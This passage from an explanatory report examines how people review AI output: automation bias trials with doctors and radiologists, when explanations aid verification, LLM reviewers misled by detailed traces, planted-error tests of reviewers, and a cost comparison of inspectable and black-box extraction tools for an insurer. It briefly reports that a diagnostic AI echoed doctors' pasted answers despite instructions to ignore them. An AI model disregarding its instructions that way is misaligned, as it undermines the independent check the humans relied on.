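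Some of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 that sets out where it and the doctor agree and disagree, and criticises each diagnosis (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*). They tested it with 70 doctors on the same cases. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors' answers before any AI help. The AI alone averaged 87%, which wasn't significantly different from either group. In the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the doctors saw the AI's opinion, and fell in 8%.

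*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which, unlike the previous one, some of the AI's advice contained planted errors. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (8.3 to 19.7).

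The 14 points are an average over all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with bad advice, it averaged about 28 points across those three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT at all, so the effect on those who did may be larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice left doctors worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline without AI, and wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below it.

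Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but even very experienced reviewers miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Few real products are wrong 30% of the time, so the study measures how people respond to wrong suggestions, not how often they receive them at work.

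Ordinary clinics may differ from these experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared notes by specialists with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which the researchers take as strong evidence that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. The result is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught a serious error. The notes would also look alike if the doctors had mostly ignored the chatbot.

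### When explanations help

Developers often respond to these results by showing users more of how the AI reached its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it lets the user verify the answer. In the paper's example, an AI claims that there is a way through a maze, and the user can't check this without solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, she can see in a few seconds whether it crosses a wall.

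Fok and Weld tested the idea against 29 published results. In 21, the explanation didn't allow verification, and the person and the AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone. In most of these, the AI had only highlighted the facts or words that influenced it most. In three more, the pair did beat both, but did equally well without the explanations. The remaining five explanations did allow verification, and the pair beat both every time. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they could already see which experiments had succeeded.

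The argument favours source links over explanations of the model. A link from "17%" to the right row of a results table is like a path drawn through a maze, because the analyst can check it much faster than she could find the number herself. Fok and Weld accept that a reader can verify a simple factual answer from a quoted passage in a trusted source. Highlighting a word that "influenced" the tool's choice doesn't help her verify the answer. Even a link can't show her what the search missed.

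Fok and Weld also claim that an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant to an individual decision. If the analyst can confirm 17% in the report, it doesn't matter for this table how the tool found the number. It matters more when she wants to know whether the tool will work on the next table, and Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help with that.

A recent trial seems at first to contradict them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those without AI by 12.2 percentage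 points (5.3 to 19.2), and more accurate than those given little or no explanation by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2).

Part of that gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers looked only at cases where every format was equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage, though they note that this also removed the cases where AI support made the most difference. The reasoning didn't clearly help radiologists reject bad advice either. They followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without it. They did worst with the list of five, adopting its first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

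In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, AI help improved people's performance more, compared with working alone, when it included explanations. The newer studies may include more explanations that people can check, or the explanations may have persuaded people to follow AI that was usually right. A buyer should therefore ask for the results from cases where the AI was wrong.

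### How detailed traces affected AI reviewers

Visible steps can also make a reviewer reject good work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied this by having five language models review restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. In one task, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The model saw four candidates, seven excerpts from customer reviews, and a recommendation that was either correct or broke exactly one criterion. When the recommendation was wrong, the excerpts always included one that revealed the error.

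The researchers kept all of that the same and varied the procedural trace, the account of how the assistant had reached its recommendation. Some recommendations had no trace, some had four short steps, and some had a detailed check of each criterion. The detailed trace also included a claim that one criterion had been re-examined. When a recommendation was wrong, it violated that same criterion.

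Despite the false claims, the models rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail. But they also rejected more of the correct ones. When the excerpts didn't name the restaurant they described, the share of correct recommendations that the models rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with a detailed one. For Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the most elaborate one. The share changed much less for two Claude Opus models.

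A plain accuracy score would make these models look less able to spot errors. Chen and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a reviewer's ability from their readiness to reject. Let *H* be the share of wrong items that a reviewer rejects and *F* the share of correct items that they reject. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

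*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A higher *d′* means that the reviewer is better at telling wrong items from correct ones, and a lower *c* means that they reject items more readily. As traces increased from none to detailed, the models' *d′* stayed roughly level, at 2.4 and then 2.7, while their *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.59.

Labelling each excerpt with its restaurant's name cut the odds of a wrongful rejection by about two-thirds. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons models gave for wrongful rejections were that an excerpt's restaurant was unclear. Labels eliminated that reason, but three of the models still rejected more correct work as the traces grew more detailed.

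These results apply fairly directly to a tool in which one model checks another, but they don't show how a person would respond to a trace. The models were given the decisive excerpt and processed it every time. A person may be tired or in a hurry and approve a table without opening any links. The doctors in the automation bias trial made the opposite mistake from the models, accepting bad advice. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when an error is hard for people or models to find. The labels are still worth testing with human reviewers. If every number in the insurer's table carried its patient group, such as "38%, severe disease only", the analyst might notice the mismatch without opening the report.

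### Making reviewers think before they see the answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that most people decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of how good it is, rather than by studying each explanation. The study therefore tested three designs to interrupt this habit. Depending on the design, users had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's answer, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

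In a test of the three designs, 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. They followed wrong advice significantly less often with these designs than when they saw the advice and explanation straight away, but they still sometimes followed it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy hard thinking, so a manager can't expect them to work equally well for everyone on a team.

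The evidence from doctors is less clear. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's opinion did no better overall than those who saw it first, and they scored 8.9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. But the AI was usually right, so doctors who let it influence them tended to gain. The order might matter more when the advice is wrong, which is when the insurer most needs a reviewer.

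The same trial found a problem with asking for the doctor's opinion first. Doctors pasted their answers into the system, and the AI tended to repeat them, even though it was instructed to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's answer 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% when the AI went first. Reviewers should therefore record their first judgement where the tool can't read it, so that the tool's opinion is independent of theirs.

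Developers can also warn people about particular answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors, inserted deliberately. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The light was based on ratings from three other language models from different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9).

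This is the most promising result here for a tool developer, because the light takes up almost none of the doctor's time. But the trial hasn't been peer reviewed, and it can't show whether the light or the benchmark figure produced the effect. The light will also fail when all three models make the same mistake, and a doctor who has learned to trust it may then check even less.

### A review procedure for the insurer

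For the review of the whole drug class, the insurer could combine these ideas as follows:

1. Before she opens the AI's table, the analyst reads the reports of the five largest trials. She writes down the main result and the patient group for each in a separate file.
2. She compares her entries with the tool's and investigates every difference. She then confirms the other critical values against their sources.
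3. A colleague independently checks the values that affect the combined result most, without seeing the analyst's corrections.
4. A second model marks values that it reads differently from the first. The analyst looks at all of these and at a random sample of the unmarked ones.
5. Either reviewer can reject the whole table, and the combined result waits until somebody has dealt with the reason.

Doing five trials by hand limits the work in the first step while guarding against errors in the results that matter most. It also gives the insurer a small independent check on the tool. If the analyst and the tool disagree on three of the five, she shouldn't go on to the other 95 trials until she knows why.

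The insurer should schedule the five hours the analyst needs for the 600 critical values before it promises the committee a date. She also needs a realistic alternative to approval, because her written authority to reject the table is of little use if rejecting it on Thursday means extracting 100 trials by hand before Friday's meeting. The committee should agree in advance that a rejected table postpones the vote.

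A second reviewer helps only if the two people miss different errors. If each finds 60% of the errors independently, together they find 84%, since both miss an error only 40% × 40% = 16% of the time. People who see an earlier approval may also relax, as the senior associate at Pinsent Masons did. Hiding the first reviewer's decision until the second has finished can prevent this and adds only a short delay.

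Alerts need a limit too. If the second model marks 300 of the 600 values, the analyst will soon click through the marks without thinking. The insurer should count how many marked values turn out to be wrong, and raise the threshold for marking a value if almost none are.

The skills that reviewers depend on are harder to protect. An analyst who has never extracted a trial's data by hand may not realise that a subgroup result can look exactly like the main one. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, sees a gap forming between new experts who know a lot about AI but less about their field, and older experts who know their field but less about AI. She recommends designing explanations that teach as well as inform. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues can't show how working with AI affects skills over time, because it measures performance on the task at hand.

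Until there is better evidence, the insurer could have new analysts extract data from their first 20 trials before seeing the tool's version, and have all analysts do a few by hand each year. If the experienced analysts' unaided accuracy falls from one year to the next, the insurer should give them more manual work, even if the tool's accuracy hasn't changed.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Some organisations have a reviewer in name only. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) described a system called PXDX at Cigna, a large US health insurer. The software checked each claim against a list of tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for the diagnosis. If the claim didn't match, a company doctor signed off on the denial, and the doctors could sign in batches without opening the patients' files. According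 to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can read a medical record that fast, so the signatures didn't mean that a doctor had considered the patient.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX isn't AI and that it speeds up payment to doctors by checking the codes on common, low-cost procedures. It also said that the check doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment, and that a doctor can resubmit a claim or appeal.

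This answer is partly fair. A simple mismatch of codes may not need a doctor to read the file, and a refused payment is less serious than a refused operation. But a patient can still end up with the bill. If the matching rule is reliable enough to work without medical judgement, Cigna could defend it by publishing how often it is wrong. A doctor's signature adds no evidence that the rule is reliable. Whether the software is AI also makes little difference, because a person who approves batches without reading them would miss a language model's errors just as easily.

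The insurer in the invented case could make the same mistake with its tool for judging patients' eligibility for the heart tablet. A reviewer who has 200 files to check in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. That might be enough to confirm that a test result is missing, but probably not to decide whether a patient with three other illnesses is an exception to the rule.

### What override rates and signatures leave out

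Vendors and managers often quote the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change. This rate alone doesn't show how carefully they review. A low rate may reflect rubber-stamping, as Cigna's case suggests, or a very accurate tool that reviewers should rarely override. When the rate is high, reviewers may be overriding a poor tool in the wrong places.

Suppose that the eligibility tool makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong. Two reviewers each override 50 decisions, so both have an override rate of 5%. Assume that overriding a wrong decision corrects it and overriding a right one makes it wrong:

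| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 10 | 45 |
| Errors left after review | 20 | 90 |

The first reviewer removes more than half of the errors and the second leaves the insurer with more errors than the tool made alone, but the override rate doesn't show this difference.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of research on AI for doctors. It argues that measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance can be meaningful, but often fail to show when the AI is useful to a clinician.

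A signature shows who accepted responsibility, and a log can show how long they spent and which links they opened. Very short times are good evidence that nobody reviewed the work properly, but longer times prove much less, because a reviewer can leave a page open during lunch, or read the right table carefully and still not notice that it covers the wrong patients. To find out whether reviewers catch errors, the insurer needs to test them on some cases where it already knows the answer. The results would also provide the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they rely on human oversight.

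### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The insurer could take a table of 600 critical values that two people have checked and ask someone outside the review team to put 20 errors into a copy. The errors should resemble mistakes the tool makes. Eight might give a result for the wrong patient group, six report the wrong outcome, and six be misread numbers. An analyst who hasn't seen the table then reviews the copy with the usual tools, instructions and time limit.

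Suppose that she finds 12 of the 20. Her detection rate is 12 ÷ 20 = 60%, but with so few errors, luck could have made a large difference. A common way to calculate the 95% interval is Wilson's formula, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 20, this gives an interval of about 39% to 78%. If the tool's next table contains 18 real errors, a 60% detection rate would leave about seven undetected, and rates within the interval would leave between four and 11. Finding 60 of 100 planted errors would narrow the interval to between 50% and 69%. The insurer could plant that many over a year by putting a few in each of several tables.

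The overall rate can hide a serious weakness in finding one kind of error. For example, the analyst might find five of the six misread numbers and five of the six wrong outcomes, but only two of the eight wrong patient groups. An error of that last kind put the 38% figure in the first heart drug review. The insurer should also remove a few results from a second copy, because reviewers need a different method to notice missing results.

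The insurer also has to count false alarms. Suppose that the analyst wrongly flags 29 of the 580 correct values, or 5%, while a colleague finds 16 of the 20 errors but wrongly flags 174 correct values, or 30%. The colleague has the better detection rate, but the formula from signal detection theory gives the analyst a *d′* of 1.9 and the colleague 1.4. The colleague is therefore worse at telling correct values from errors, and finds more errors by flagging far more values. The insurer might still prefer the colleague for a decision where a missed error would be very expensive, if someone has time to check 174 false alarms.

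People check more carefully when they know they are being tested. The insurer can reduce this effect by telling staff that some tables during the year will contain planted errors, without saying which. Whoever plants the errors must keep a list of them, and the software should not combine any results until that person has restored every value. Nobody should plant errors in a current patient's record, so a hospital would have to use copies of old cases.

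The insurer should use the results to improve the procedure, not to rank staff. If a low score can keep someone from being promoted, reviewers will flag everything slightly odd or tell each other which tables contain the errors. The insurer learns more by changing one thing and repeating the test with new errors. For example, it could label every number with its patient group and see whether the analysts find more than two of the eight wrong groups. Even a rise from two to six could be luck, since a difference at least that large would occur about 13% of the time if the labels had no effect. The insurer should plant more wrong groups before it decides that the labels work.

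## Comparing an inspectable workflow with a black-box tool

Planted errors show how well the insurer's analysts review one tool's output. To choose between two tools, the insurer also needs to know how often each is wrong, how long a check takes, and how many errors remain when the time for checking runs out. A black-box tool that is nearly always right could leave fewer errors than an inspectable workflow, even if its users check very little.

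A vendor's demonstration isn't enough to decide between an inspectable workflow and a black-box tool. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested 72 combinations of AI model, setup and document task from financial services. In 57 of them, the tool got one case completely right in one run, which is about as much as a buyer sees in a demonstration. Only 32 of those 57 also met a stricter standard, which required 99% accuracy across all cases and runs, the same output each time, quotations that appear in the source, and confidence scores that help separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard is one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs, so another buyer might set it lower.

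### How to run the comparison

The insurer can compare the tools on reviews it has already finished, with the analysts who will use whichever tool it buys. Two people who won't test the tools extract the correct values from the sources, separately and without seeing either tool's output, and a third settles their disagreements. Research Synthesis Methods, a journal that publishes evaluations of such tools, requires authors to disclose any risk that the test data was in a model's training data. Published reviews carry that risk, so the insurer should include some of its own unpublished reviews.

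The agreed answers can be wrong too. One of Ahuja's answers put a client above the legal size thresholds when its figures were below all of them. Two models lost marks for being right, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake. When a tool disagrees with the agreed answer, somebody who doesn't know which tool it was should check the source.

Each analyst should use both tools, but on different reviews, so that nobody sees the same values twice. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a design the insurer could copy. Seventeen clinical research staff looked for side effects in medical notes, with and without AI. They had an hour's training and some practice first, and the researchers randomly varied which method each person used first and which notes they reviewed with it. The insurer should add a third set of reviews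 that analysts complete using its present method, because both tools might be worse than that method.

Everyone in the comparison gets the same number of hours. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger comparison called CESAR, which will test AI tools against a human-only process during updates of real Cochrane reviews. CESAR will measure the time from the start of a task to a verified output, and will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see how much the results vary.

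*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recommends a blind audit in which, when the time is up, an auditor who doesn't know which tool produced a table counts its wrong and missing values. It also explains why timing alone misleads. Suppose two analysts get the same AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving both wrong figures in it.

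A small comparison may not show a clear difference. In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, all nine items extracted with AI and all 11 extracted without it were correct, and the time saving of about eight minutes could have been due to chance. The insurer should recruit more analysts before it adds more values per analyst, because one person's results tend to be similar. When Lijo simulated 16 workers doing 15 tasks each and ignored that similarity, intervals that should have contained the true answer 95% of the time did so only 88% of the time.

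### Counting all the human effort

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed that organisations keep a workflow record for each AI-assisted process. Unlike an audit trail, it describes how the whole process performs and not how one decision was made. It should cover:

- the existing process and what the new one is meant to achieve
- the tasks the AI may do and how much authority it has
- the points where people review, override or escalate
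- the handling of unusual cases, breakdowns and recovery
- significant errors, and actions by the AI that nobody approved
- total effort, including verification and repair
- effects on staff's skills, learning, careers, control over their work and satisfaction.

The proposal came out of a workshop, and Wu and colleagues don't report a trial of it. Buyers are most likely to get the entry for total effort wrong. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model took 26.6 seconds per study, but with human review the work took nearly 14 minutes, which was 22 minutes faster than a person working alone. Review also limits how much time a better model could save. Lijo uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Unless review got quicker, even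 a perfect model that answered instantly couldn't make that process more than 3.7 times faster.

The insurer should log setup, checking, repair and waiting separately. Figalová and colleagues recorded 46 minutes of screening by GPT-5.4 and 1,176 minutes by one researcher, but they warn against comparing the two directly, because a person can do something else while a model runs. Analysts should record their time as they work rather than estimate it afterwards. According to Lijo, a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that software developers' estimates of how much AI had sped them up were off by about 40 percentage points.

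The comparison should divide setup time evenly among the reviews that use the setup. If an analyst spends 20 hours writing inclusion rules and ten reviews use them, two hours should count toward each review. If the tool is set up for a single review, all 20 hours count toward that review.

### A worked comparison

Suppose each tool extracts 1,000 values and the insurer allows ten hours for checking. The black-box tool is wrong on 2% of values and gives no links, so the analyst needs three minutes to find and check each one. The inspectable workflow is wrong on 4%, but its links let her check each value in 30 seconds. If she can't check every value, she checks a random sample. She catches 90% of the errors in the values she checks.

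| | Black-box tool | Inspectable workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 20 | 40 |
| Values checked in ten hours | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors among the checked values | 4 | 40 |
| Errors found | 3.6 | 36 |
| Errors left | 16.4 | 4 |

The less accurate tool leaves about a quarter as many errors. In general, the number left is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *c* × *d*)

where *N* is the number of values, *e* the tool's error rate, *c* the share of values that someone checks and *d* the detection rate. *Flow-by-Flow (2026)* expresses the time limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*. The number of outputs times the time each one needs must fit within the reviewers' time. The black-box tool would need 50 hours and has ten.

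*Flow-by-Flow* also points out that organisations respond only to the errors they find. A manager who counted corrections would see about four for the black-box tool and 36 for the workflow, and might wrongly cancel the workflow's contract.

The workflow's advantage depends on every number in the example. If the others stay the same, it disappears when:

- the detection rate for the workflow falls below 59%, since 40 × (1 − 0.59) = 16.4
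- the black-box tool's error rate falls below about 0.49%
- a check in the workflow takes more than about 55 seconds
- setting up the workflow uses more than about four and a half of the ten hours.

At an error rate of 0.4%, for example, the black-box tool would leave about 3.3 errors and win.

Repair time makes less difference. The workflow's checks take 500 minutes, which leaves less than three minutes to fix each of the 36 errors. If every repair took five minutes with either tool, the analyst could check about 880 of the workflow's values and would leave eight errors uncorrected, compared with more than 16 for the black-box tool.

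The time per check is the least certain number. In *PageGuide*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people to verify an AI's answers about web pages. Highlighting the evidence on the page raised their accuracy from 65% to 77%, but cut the average time only from 73 seconds to 67. If links reduced the insurer's analyst's time per check by the same proportion, she would check 218 of the workflow's values in ten hours and leave about 32 errors, twice as many as with the black-box tool. Links should save more time in a 30-page trial report than on a web page, but the insurer needs to time some checks before relying on the estimate of 30 seconds.

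The black-box tool might also do better if it showed the analyst where to look. Ahuja estimated that, to keep the remaining errors to 1%, people would have to check all of a tool's output if it gave no confidence scores, but only 49% if it gave scores and cited sources. The method kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 cases. On summaries of real financial filings, however, the scores were hardly better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones.

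### Whether visible steps make reviewers complacent

People might catch fewer errors in a detailed display because it looks trustworthy. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge (2025)*, people had a relevant fact they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw only its answer, and more than 81% when they also saw its reasoning. *Critical or Compliant? (2025)* reports that people who trusted a model and agreed with it more also noticed fewer flaws in its reasoning, although that doesn't show which caused the other.

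Law, Li and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. They ran two online experiments with 90 people each, using a chatbot that analysed visits to a shopping website. In one experiment, participants who could see the steps and intermediate results behind a number rated wrong numbers as less accurate than participants who saw program code or no explanation did. In the other, where every number was right, participants who could see the steps rated the numbers as more accurate than those who saw no explanation did.

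The difference may arise because Law and colleagues displayed calculations that a user could follow, while a model's reasoning is an argument for its own answer. Even a better display may change nothing if the reviewer is short of time. In *PaperTrail (2026)*, 26 researchers trusted an AI's text less when they could compare its claims with the evidence, but edited it much as they did when it had ordinary citations.

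None of these studies measured a fall in detection from 90% to 59%. But the starting rate of 90% may be too high, because the analyst found only 60% of the planted errors. If detection were 60% with both tools, the workflow would leave 16 errors and the black-box tool 17.6, a difference too small to decide a purchase. The insurer would then gain more from improving its review procedure than from choosing the right vendor.

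### What the sum leaves out

The sum counts every error equally, although a wrong patient group matters far more than a wrong country. CESAR defines a major error as one that could lead to false conclusions if uncorrected. The insurer could use this definition to sort the remaining errors, then recalculate the combined result from each table to see whether the committee would have voted differently. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner says nobody has yet measured how much AI errors affect review findings.

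The sum also treats the two tools as equally fast, because both use the full ten hours. If one finishes sooner, Lijo suggests dividing the time it saves by the number of extra errors it leaves. Suppose the black-box tool takes six hours instead of ten and leaves 12 more errors. It saves 20 minutes per extra error, so it is worth buying only if correcting an error later takes less than 20 minutes. A correction that quick seems very unlikely for a coverage decision that a manufacturer may appeal against.

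A black-box tool's errors can be easier to correct when they cluster. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues found that their tool got about 9% of patient characteristics wrong but 25% of costs. In the insurer's case, all 20 black-box errors might come from one badly scanned report. If the analyst checks 180 values at random and keeps an hour in reserve, she has about a 97% chance of catching at least one of them. She can then recheck the whole report, which will probably leave about two errors instead of 16. This works only if she recognises that the errors have a common cause.

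This comparison leaves out two advantages of the workflow. Its visible steps make it easier to contest a result and to learn from failures. If 25 of the 40 errors involve the wrong patient group, a clearer definition of the group might prevent most of them next time. With a black-box tool, the insurer can report the errors to the vendor and hope for a better version.

### When to choose each design

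Wu and colleagues would give AI more freedom when the stakes are limited, a qualified person can easily inspect the output, and people can correct an error before it does serious harm. A black-box tool can be a good choice under those conditions, particularly if outcomes arrive quickly. The insurer might use one to send incoming letters to the right department. A department that gets the wrong letter sends it back the next day, so the insurer learns the error rate with almost no extra work, and nobody needs to know why the tool chose that department.

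Strong outcome testing takes more work when somebody has to check each answer by hand. To be 95% confident that the black-box extraction tool is wrong on less than 0.49% of values, the insurer would have to check about 610 random values and find no errors. At three minutes each, that takes about 31 hours. A tool with a true error rate of 0.4% would fail this test more than nine times in ten, so the insurer would need either a much larger sample or a much better tool. Testing this much makes sense for a task that the tool repeats thousands of times a year, as long as the insurer tests again when the model changes.

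For some decisions, people need a traceable basis however accurate the tool is. If the eligibility tool is 99.9% accurate and refuses a patient, she can't tell from that figure whether hers is the one case in 1,000 it gets wrong. A lawyer has to check every citation before filing. Other decisions, such as whether the insurer was right to cover the heart tablet, have no outcome to test against. They may also depend on choices that belong to the committee, such as how much weight to give a trial in younger patients. Where the law requires a reviewable basis, that requirement still applies when the tool tests well.

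### Findings that should rule out a tool

The approver should set the limits before seeing any results. Flemyng acknowledges in *Right tool, right job* that researchers haven't agreed on how well a tool must perform. CESAR will stop using an extraction tool if it finds less than 92% of the data it should, or if more than 3% of its values contain major errors. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, the human-only process found 86.5%. If both projects measure this the same way, people working without AI would fall below CESAR's 92% limit, so the approver should also compare each tool with the insurer's current method.

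Any of these findings should lead the approver to reject a tool, whether or not it shows its steps:

- With the same total effort, analysts leave more major errors than they do by the present method.
- An error that would have changed the decision gets through review, and nobody can show how to prevent it next time.
- Analysts can't finish the necessary checks in the hours they will really have.
- Repeated runs on the same sources lead to different decisions.
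- The only evidence of accuracy comes from the vendor's own studies, and the vendor won't allow an independent test.
- The insurer has no way to monitor the tool or find out when the vendor changes the model.
- The decision needs reasons that the tool can't supply, or the steps on the screen don't match what the software did.
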